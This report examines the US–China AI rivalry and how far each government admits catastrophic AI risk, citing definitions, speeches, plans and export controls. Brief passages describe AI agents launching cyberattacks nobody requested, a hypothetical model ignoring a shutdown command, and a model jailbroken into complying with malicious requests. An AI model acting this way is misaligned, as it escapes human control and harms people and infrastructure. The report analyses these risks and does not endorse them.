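# US–China rivalry and the willingness of each government to admit catastrophic AI risk

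## What counts as a rivalry narrative, and what counts as admitting the risk?

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence, and each government sees the other as its chief competitor. Officials in both countries have also said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If AI might kill great numbers of people or escape human control, there is a case for building it more slowly, but officials in both capitals have argued, roughly, that slowing down would only give the other country the lead. Whether that argument is sound, and whether either government has acted on its own warnings, depends partly on what counts as a warning.

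Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported a White House statement that China had also agreed to the term. In most other writing, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, but US officials who speak of "SI chips" mean ordinary AI chips.

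### The technology and the danger

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in November 2023 but no longer is.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse, accident or AI systems acting against what people intend. The usual example of misuse is a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop such weapons.

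*Loss of control* is harder to define, and which governments count as having admitted the risk depends on the definition. Broadly, it means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intent. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for general-purpose systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their wording because it excludes lesser mishaps, but notes that humanity might survive even an irreversible loss of control, though permanently marginalized. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that ignored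 a shutdown command in a laboratory would arguably qualify, even if nobody outside the laboratory noticed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and did not find one clear enough to act on. The stricter definition is more useful for judging governments, because an official can admit that a model might misbehave without admitting any risk of catastrophe.

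Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of the kind of risk the strict sense is meant to cover. Earlier in 2026, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets nobody had chosen, causing little damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of one of the companies concerned.

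The remedy in Amodei's essay is *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Companies keep training models, but they take the time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm this. For example, a developer would be pacing if it held back a finished model until outside evaluators had examined how it was trained.

### The rivalry

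The most common objection to slowing AI development is that China, or America, would not join in. A *rivalry narrative* is an account of AI as a contest between states that someone uses to justify a policy on speed, safety or trade. Senator Ted Cruz gave one in 2025 when he announced a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to saddle developers with European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes Cruz, treats this kind of talk as a political tool that makes domestic regulators less ambitious and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

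A claim about US–China competition becomes a rivalry narrative when someone uses it to support a policy decision. A remark that Chinese models are catching up is, on its own, an observation, and possibly a correct one. President Trump's line to reporters in Ireland in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins", qualifies because he was playing down the need to slow development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

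Many rivalry narratives contain a more specific claim, the *argument from the rival*: our side must not slow AI development, because the other side would not slow down and would gain a dangerous lead. This argument combines a prediction about what the rival would do, a prediction about who would then be ahead, and a judgement that being behind would be dangerous. Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

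A narrative can be true, but some writers think this one is false. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US–China race began as a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. On that view, the stronger forms of the narrative come almost entirely from the West, and many of the people promoting it stand to gain from light regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) more cautiously finds that the narrative has taken hold in the United States, and that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. But if the narrative spreads, China might feel compelled to race, and the narrative would then have helped cause the race it describes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*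 finds that the arms-race framing is also used against regulation in China, which fits poorly with the idea that it is a Western product.

A rivalry narrative also does not rule out an admission of risk. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One cannot infer a government's view of the danger from its view of the competition, so the two need separate scores.

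*Export controls*, the main practical instrument of the rivalry on the American side, are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They are meant to slow a rival, unlike pacing, which governs a country's own speed. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in order to keep an edge. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences.

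The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), justifies the rule by national security and the need to stop companies getting round existing restrictions. It doesn't mention accidents or loss of control. So a government can impose strict, binding and expensive rules on AI without admitting any catastrophic risk.

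### Five steps of acknowledgement

Comparing the two governments requires a scale for how far an admission goes. The scale below was created for this report, and neither government uses it.

1. General words about risk. An official says that AI brings dangers as well as benefits and that countries should manage them.
2. Naming a catastrophic risk. An official, or a text to which the government puts its name, identifies a danger such as loss of control or mass-casualty misuse.
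3. Writing it into official policy. The named risk appears in a strategy, plan or standard from which the government's own agencies work.
4. Binding one's own developers. Companies must by law test for the risk, report incidents or hold back unsafe models.
5. Accepting a mutual limit that costs speed. Both governments agree to develop frontier AI more slowly than they could.

California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 is an example of step 4. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the law counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. It is a state law, however, so it does not count as a step by the federal government. The last part of Amodei's plan is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, with some way of verifying that each complies. That would amount to step 5 if it ever produced a limit.

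Some cases fall between the steps. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Bessent described a further understanding in November that humans should take part in military decisions. Both are mutual, but neither reaches step 5, because neither a reporting channel nor a rule about military use slows AI development.

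A government need not climb the steps in order. It could impose binding rules on its developers to prevent bioweapons misuse without ever mentioning loss of control. It can also move back down, for instance when a new administration repeals what the last one enacted. A policy on a high step may still be unwise, since a mutual limit might be badly designed or one side might cheat.

### Why a speech and a rule are different evidence

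In September 2026 Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins, and in the same month he agreed with Xi to hold a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits". Someone could select quotations to show either that he sees AI as a contest or that he acknowledges its risks. Speakers generally give up little by making a speech, tailor it to the audience, and can abandon its position later without repealing anything.

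A binding rule on a country's own developers is closer to what political scientists call a *costly signal*, an act that a government would not take unless it meant what it said. Such a rule delays products and angers powerful companies. If the rival does not follow, it may also reduce the lead that is vital according to the rivalry narrative. A government that privately thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to accept these consequences.

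A government might regulate AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The chip rule shows a government accepting losses for the sake of the competition, and a domestic AI law could serve censorship or industrial policy just as well as safety. A rule therefore counts towards acknowledgement only when its text, or the officials who made it, tie it to catastrophic risk. The evidence is strongest when the rule requires the government to give something up and its text gives that risk as the reason.

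Public statements still have some value as evidence. Xi told the Washington summit that AI development should always be under human control. Eight weeks later, at the November meeting in Shenzhen, he said almost the same thing, according to the official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The repetition suggests that this is probably China's settled line and not an improvisation, though Xi can say it without having to act on it.

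### The common starting point at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about frontier AI at a summit Britain convened at Bletchley Park, according to a UK government press release (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers highly capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities.

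The signatories described the danger fairly plainly. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' most significant capabilities. They attributed the risks to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They wrote that these problems arose partly because nobody fully understood the capabilities, which made them hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

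That puts the Declaration at step 2. The signatories applied the word "catastrophic" to unintentional harm as well as deliberate harm. A strict reader could object, with some justification, that "issues of control" is milder than loss of control and that the text never mentions extinction.

It stops at a promise of step 3. The governments resolved to build "respective risk-based policies", which they said might differ with national circumstances. They agreed only to "encourage" companies to be transparent about their plans to measure and contain dangerous capabilities. They set no limit on anyone's speed and recommended that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They did not mention competition between states.

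The Declaration is an unusually clean baseline because the US and Chinese governments accepted the same words on the same day. It was also easy to join, because with so many governments agreeing together, neither rival had to worry much about looking more timid than the other. The Biden administration signed for the United States, so the Declaration is weak evidence of what the Trump administration believes.

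The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a mandate from leaders at the Bletchley summit, contains a hint that the two governments later diverged. The 2026 edition lists the countries and organisations that nominated members to its advisory panel, and the list includes China but not the United States. This is weak evidence, because the panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, and a government can stay away from a panel without denying the risk.

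### Main dates, 2023 to 2026

- **1 November 2023:** The United States, China and 26 other countries, with the European Union, agree on the Bletchley Declaration.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **February 2025:** Paris hosts the third summit in the Bletchley series, after Seoul in May 2024.
- **September 2025:** California enacts Senate Bill 53.
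- **February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing the frontier.
- **23 September 2026:** The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face brief the UN Security Council on AI risks.
- **24–25 September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- **15 November 2026:** The Commerce Department extends export controls to remote use of advanced chips (news reports date the rule to 16 November).
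- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss human control of AI.

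## Why does Washington say it cannot slow down?

Nobody in Washington seems to have published the argument from the rival as a list of premises. Officials, advisers and company executives usually state one or two parts of it and leave the rest to the audience. Put together from their reports, speeches and testimony, it runs roughly like this:

1. Leadership in AI will decide military and economic power.
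2. China is close behind the United States.
3. China would not slow down if the United States did.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of developing AI quickly.
5. Therefore the United States should not slow down.

The argument works only while the American lead is real but small. If China were five years behind, the United States could pause for a year with little risk to its lead, and if China were already far ahead, there would be no lead to protect. It matters even more whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than moving fast, because without that comparison the argument shows only that slowing down has a disadvantage. The comparison requires some estimate of both dangers, but American advocates have written a great deal about what China would do with a lead and much less about how likely a catastrophe becomes if everyone hurries.

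The other premises are easy to find in print. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, predicted in its *2024 Report to Congress* that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". Amodei said in spring 2025 that whoever established dominance in AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. With so much economic and military value at stake, he found it "hard to imagine them slowing down significantly", referring to both countries. On his account, each country had about as much reason as the other to doubt its rival's restraint.

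### What a Chinese lead would cost

Some people who argue that the US cannot slow down fear military defeat. Others fear the spread of authoritarian values, the loss of economic dominance, or the loss of time for safety work. Speakers often treat these fears as the same, but they support different policies.

The military version of the argument has the highest stakes. In January 2025, Amodei predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such systems, but Amodei doubted that the balance would last, because China could direct more talent, money and industrial capacity to military uses. Even parity is therefore a danger in this argument. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its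 allies would have the systems, and they might use them to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei added that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on two possible futures for the US–China competition, argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built an equivalent model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had time to patch the vulnerabilities. The company expects a government to be able to deploy such a capability within weeks of a model's completion.

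The values version of the argument does not depend on the prospect of war. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic worries that AI could remove that need. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. A related concern is which country's AI the rest of the world will use. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that the leading country would shape the global order, and that it mattered enormously whether democratic or authoritarian values set the standard.

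The economic version of the argument is about winning markets and setting technical standards. The Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. This may well be true, but on its own it is the weakest reason to accept a catastrophic risk. A country that loses the market for AI services is poorer than it might have been, and it is hard to see how that could be worse than mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

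Advocates of the safety version admit the danger that the others tend to leave out. Anthropic argues in *2028* that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and would make governments afraid to regulate. It wants democracies to secure a 12-to-24-month lead instead. A lead improves safety only if somebody eventually uses part of it to go more slowly, so this view is incompatible with the claim that the United States must never slow down. Yet Anthropic described the "breathing room" in its favourable scenario as time for democracies to set rules and norms, and the paper did not recommend that American developers slow down. Amodei asked them to do so four months later, in September 2026.

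### From more money to fewer rules

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through a 2018 defence bill, used the rivalry to ask for money. The commissioners wrote in their final report that "we must win the AI competition", as quoted in The Washington Times (2021). Their chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted more money, more talent and stronger leadership, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press. His vice chair, Robert Work, complained in written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that the government was "neither organizing nor investing to win" against a committed competitor. A member of Congress could agree with all of this and still favour strict safety rules.

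The commissioners did claim that China would probably not keep its promises, but the claim was about autonomous weapons. Their draft report advised the United States not to join a global ban on these weapons because commitments from countries such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", as quoted by Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The final report warned against unchecked use of the weapons but still opposed the ban.

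By November 2024 the Review Commission was asking Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains. Companies would get multiyear government contracts, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies a priority rating to put the project ahead of other work. The program was the first of 32 recommendations in a report that all 12 commissioners voted for.

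The commissioners' findings on AI were less alarming than their recommendation. They described the United States and China as "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a group, including batteries, where China has a clear advantage. In AI, they found that the United States led in models and total computing power, and that with its partners it led in advanced chips. China was advancing rapidly but having "mixed success". A country in the US position needs a crash programme only if the first to reach AGI gains an advantage that a close second does not. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, seemed to think it would. He told Axios (2025) that everyone appeared to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover".

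Vice President JD Vance made the rhetoric famous at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories.

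Vance talked about winning, but most of his case against regulation would apply even if China had no AI industry. He said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. His examples of bad rules were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its data protection regulation. In a separate part of the speech, transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, military purposes and propaganda, and promised to block them.

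The Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and it opens with a statement from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, three senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, compared the contest to the space race and wrote that America and its allies had to win this one too. They referred only to "competitors", but readers knew they meant China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarised the policy as a bid for supremacy in the race with China.

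The White House argued that the private sector had to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for the United States to keep global leadership. Trump had already rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which the White House said foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime. Federal agencies would look for other rules that unnecessarily hindered AI and revise or repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission would review investigations begun under Biden to see whether they rested on legal theories that burdened innovation.

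The three officials left several steps out of this argument. In the introduction, they promised to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", but they did not predict whether China would slow down or compare a Chinese lead with an American accident. They treated winning as the goal from the first sentence. Once a government does that, any rule that causes delay seems to help the other side, and nobody has to ask how long the delay would be or what the rule would achieve.

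That question matters most for the campaign against state AI laws. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state regulation had put it into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a budget bill, but Congress took it out. Under the White House's subsequent Action Plan, agencies with discretionary AI funding would consider each state's regulatory climate and limit the funding where state rules might make it less effective. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at CNAS, a Washington security think tank, Vivek Chilukuri saw this as an attempt to achieve much the same effect as the moratorium. The funding provision's effect would depend on how broadly the administration defined "AI-related" funds.

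The White House made an exception for "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation, but did not say which laws qualified. California enacted Senate Bill 53 two months later, so the threat did not deter the state with the most at stake. Competition with China is also a weak argument against such laws. Reporting critical safety incidents takes some staff time, but the requirement would have to delay models by months before it could cost the United States its lead.

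### Using the rivalry to slow China

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 because they did not think its leaders were taking the technology's risks seriously enough. Their new company, Anthropic, has nevertheless become one of the most persistent in invoking the rivalry with China. It accepts most of the premises of the argument that the United States cannot slow down, but concludes that because a Chinese lead would be so dangerous, the United States should slow China down by denying it chips.

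In January 2025, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at a reported training cost of about $6 million, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in an essay that the cost of reaching any given level of ability was already falling about fourfold each year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. Companies respond to falling costs by training better models for the same money, so the side with more chips still ends up ahead. DeepSeek reportedly had around 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought a country could smuggle or hide purchases on that scale, but not the tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips that he expected the next stage to need.

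Chhabra made the same case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. He said China led in several of the things AI needs. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It also trained more scientists and engineers, and its manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's. It lagged seriously only in chips. The best American designs were about four times as capable as China's best, and American companies produced far more of them, probably around a hundred times as many. He therefore called chips the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. He praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's top generation of chips, Blackwell, off the Chinese market, and urged it to refuse sales of the slightly older H200 class too. If it relaxed the controls, he said,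 people would come to see the decision as a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic presented Washington's choice as two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, it does nothing, and Chinese laboratories stay within a few months of the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models (distillation). Anthropic wanted stricter controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI.

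The paper also contains some evidence that a Chinese lead in AI would be less safe. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8% for American reference models. Anthropic acknowledges that more Chinese researchers now worry about safety, but does not think their laboratories' practices have caught up. These figures describe laboratories that were behind and short of chips, which may have put them under more pressure to neglect safety, so they are weaker evidence of how a Chinese company with a comfortable lead would behave.

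Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. This view conflicts with the Review Commission's picture of a dash to AGI. If there is no finish line, arriving a little later is a disadvantage, but not necessarily a decisive one.

Amodei was open to some cooperation despite the rivalry. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that AI acting against human interests could threaten all of humanity, and he was relatively hopeful about a narrow agreement on that danger, comparable to measures on nuclear safety. He thought strong evidence that the danger was imminent might make more cooperation possible, but he did not expect this to change the competition between the two countries.

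### Using the rivalry to sell chips

Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same contest, arguing that China's developers should build on American technology and that shutting them out helps Chinese chip makers such as Huawei. The economic version of Washington's argument supports this position fairly well. If the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the standards, selling chips abroad helps the United States by enlarging its ecosystem and keeping customers from Huawei.

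The administration accepts this reasoning for much of the world. Janet Egan, another contributor to the CNAS commentary, contrasted Biden's emphasis on restricting chips with Trump's promotion of American AI overseas, including large deals with Gulf states. Companies welcomed the change, and the chip designer Arm praised the plans "to promote exports of the U.S. AI stack" in a statement collected by The American Presidency Project. But the Action Plan aimed those exports at allies and partners and called for stricter enforcement of the controls on China, so a company could praise it without taking a position on Chinese sales. Chilukuri noted that openly seeking "dominance" could make foreign governments, which already worry about depending on American cloud providers, reluctant to build on American technology.

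Chhabra argued against the hope that China would become addicted to American chips. He told the senators that the only addiction the Communist Party would tolerate was other nations' addiction to Chinese technology. He expected Beijing to buy what it needed until its own industry could replace the imports, as he believed had happened with 5G telecommunications equipment.

In spring 2025 Amodei conceded that export controls might be stimulating China's chip industry, but he expected it to need ten or twenty years to close the gap, and he thought the next ten years were the ones that mattered. A year later Anthropic saw little evidence that China's efforts to make its own chips would challenge American leadership. The company pointed out that Beijing had begun its big chip subsidies before the controls existed, and one analysis projected that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power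 as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The two sides of this dispute disagree about what it means to lead in AI. Anthropic ranks the ability of the best models above their adoption at home or their sales abroad, so it would give up revenue to keep China's models behind. Advocates of chip sales care more about whose technology the world uses. Both sides can cite the Action Plan, which calls for the world's most powerful systems and its largest ecosystem, so appeals to rivalry do very little to settle the dispute over chips.

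### Doubts about the race and the people promoting it

The defeat of the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation showed how little the rivalry argument influenced Congress when it conflicted with other concerns. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Senators of both parties were willing to let states regulate AI, whatever the effect on the race with China. The vote does not show that they all rejected the rivalry narrative, since a senator can want to beat China and also want states to protect children from chatbots.

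Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks the United States and China are hardly in a race, because they want very different things from AI. He made the point in May 2026 on *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, an episode of the New York Times podcast Interesting Times with Ross Douthat. If Chan is right, the United States could slow down in the area it cares about most without China rushing to take its place there. Sebastian Mallaby accepts that the two countries are competing, but he argued on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that American policymakers have set themselves goals that partly conflict: staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. A policy aimed only at staying ahead may lose public support.

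404 Media, a technology news site, objected that Amodei's DeepSeek essay seemed to offer a choice between a world dominated by an all-powerful American AI and one dominated by an all-powerful Chinese AI. Amodei had considered a world with two AI powers, but he expected China to gain the upper hand in it. It is much easier to argue for a decisive lead after ruling out a stable balance.

Technology companies also have a financial interest in US AI policy. The 15 members of the National Security Commission on AI included serving executives of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, and they recommended that the government spend billions of dollars on AI. The Review Commission's AGI programme would have worked through contracts with AI companies. Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*, reported that critics called the Action Plan a big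 favour to Big Tech. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that it wants to deprive of chips, while Nvidia would earn money from selling to them.

Defenders can reasonably reply that an executive who profits from a claim may still be right, and that the people with the most technical knowledge of AI mostly work for companies that build it. Some of these companies have also accepted costs. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, which presumably loses it customers. The Review Commission, a public body, backed the AGI programme without a dissenting vote. Supporters of deregulation also fault the earlier policy. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* describes the Biden administration's approach as fear-based and over-regulatory.

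They can also point to Xi, whom Chhabra quoted as telling the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". These remarks are good evidence that China's leader wants to catch up, and they count against the idea that Americans invented the whole contest. They do not show whether China would refuse to slow down if the United States offered to do the same.

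## Why does Beijing say it cannot fall behind?

Chinese planners fear that China will stay behind the United States in AI, while American advisers fear losing their country's lead. In the planners' view, depending on foreigners for a decisive technology leaves a country open to coercion, and China needs AI for the economic growth its security requires. They see American export controls as a sign that the United States means to keep China behind. They conclude that China must develop AI quickly, with its own chips and software, and should distrust any proposal that would freeze the present ranking.

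Officials put the points about coercion and growth in plain words. Scholars and newspaper columnists are more willing to say that talk of safety may be a trap. The official case relies on set phrases, of which these matter most for AI:

| Date | Occasion | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | AI development plan | 国际竞争的新焦点 | a new focus of international competition |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | 发展和安全并重 | equal weight for development and security |
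| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | 占领先机、赢得优势 | seize the lead and win the advantage |
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | 自主可控 | autonomous and controllable |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" policy | 生产力革命性跃迁 | a revolutionary leap in productivity |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 抢占科技发展制高点 | seize the commanding heights of science and technology |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 在发展中固安全，在安全中谋发展 | strengthen security through development, pursue development in security |

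### "The backward get beaten"

The familiar Chinese maxim 落后就要挨打 ("the backward get beaten") is a lesson drawn from the country's defeats by foreign powers in the nineteenth century. The State Council, China's cabinet, made a similar argument in its AI development plan of July 2017. It wrote that the major developed countries were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council added that China's own security situation had become more complex, so the country had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative".

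The planners openly admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers. They wanted China to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020 and to lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030, they wanted it to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" and hold the "commanding heights of AI technology", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

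Washington banned exports of Nvidia's high-end chips to China in October 2022 (Asia Times, 2026), when China's ambition to lead was already five years old. The ban is now Chinese commentators' main complaint, and it explains Beijing's hurry to make its own chips, but it cannot be why Beijing first wanted to lead.

Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools if it was to 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. Translations differ in how aggressive they make this sound. CSIS, a Washington think tank, uses "take the lead and gain an advantage" in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, uses "seize this critical moment and win superiority" in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The Chinese supports either reading. Xi also wanted the party to take the initiative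 in AI "development and governance", so he had in mind writing rules as well as building models.

China's legislature passed the current five-year plan, which promises "extraordinary measures" to support advanced technology, on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual text apparently based on the draft, the planners warn of a growing threat from "hegemonism", a word Chinese officials commonly use for American conduct. They reserve the extraordinary measures for fields where China depends on foreign suppliers, such as integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software.

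DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) collects several specialists' comparisons of the plan with its predecessor. The economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, found the new plan more focused on security. Planners in 2021 treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation, while those behind the new plan wrote about breaking bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies.

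People who think China is racing often quote the phrase "commanding heights". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes it alongside Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins. The two are similar in their competitive spirit, but the sentence she quotes is about science and technology as a whole. In the chapter on spreading AI through the economy, the planners applied the phrase to AI's *industrial applications* (人工智能产业应用制高点), whereas in 2017 they had applied it to AI technology itself.

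### Development as a form of security

Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the internet security company Qihoo 360 and a member of China's main political advisory body, says the biggest security risk in AI is falling behind, according to the investment website Insider Monkey. Others in China make the same point with the phrase 不发展是最大的不安全 ("not developing is the greatest insecurity").

Official statements are milder. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*) asks all countries to give equal weight to development and security, and the 2026 plan is similarly balanced. But if development is itself a source of security, anyone who proposes slowing it down has to show that the gain in safety outweighs the loss of security, which is hard to show for a danger that has not yet arrived.

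The Chinese language makes the argument easier to make, because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". The same word covers a model that misbehaves and a country that cannot defend itself. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a Chinese journal article on AI safety governance, lists the ways China is putting its approach into practice, and the first is speeding up its own AI development. An American safety researcher would probably see that as adding to the risk.

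Some Chinese strategists see safety work as a way to win. An essay from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that great powers must always stay among the leaders in technology. It adds that AI differs from earlier technologies because safety and governance are "the key to victory" (决胜的关键).

Beijing's economic argument has changed little since 2017, when planners called AI a "new engine" for a slowing economy. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*, the State Council set targets for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants more than 70% of the relevant users to have new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In her part of Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati wrote that Beijing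 sees AI's greatest promise in upgrading manufacturing, and she described security and development as goals that both reinforce and compete with each other.

The need for growth is a good reason to use AI widely, but a poor reason to race to build the most advanced models. A factory can detect faulty parts with a year-old model. China could probably meet most of its adoption targets even if every laboratory stopped training larger models tomorrow.

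The party is also concerned with its own survival. China's 2017 AI plan said AI would play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability, partly by detecting shifts in what groups of people think and feel. Lonergan notes that Beijing considers the regime's security as well as international security when it judges AI's risks. Falling behind could therefore also leave the party with weaker tools for watching its own population.

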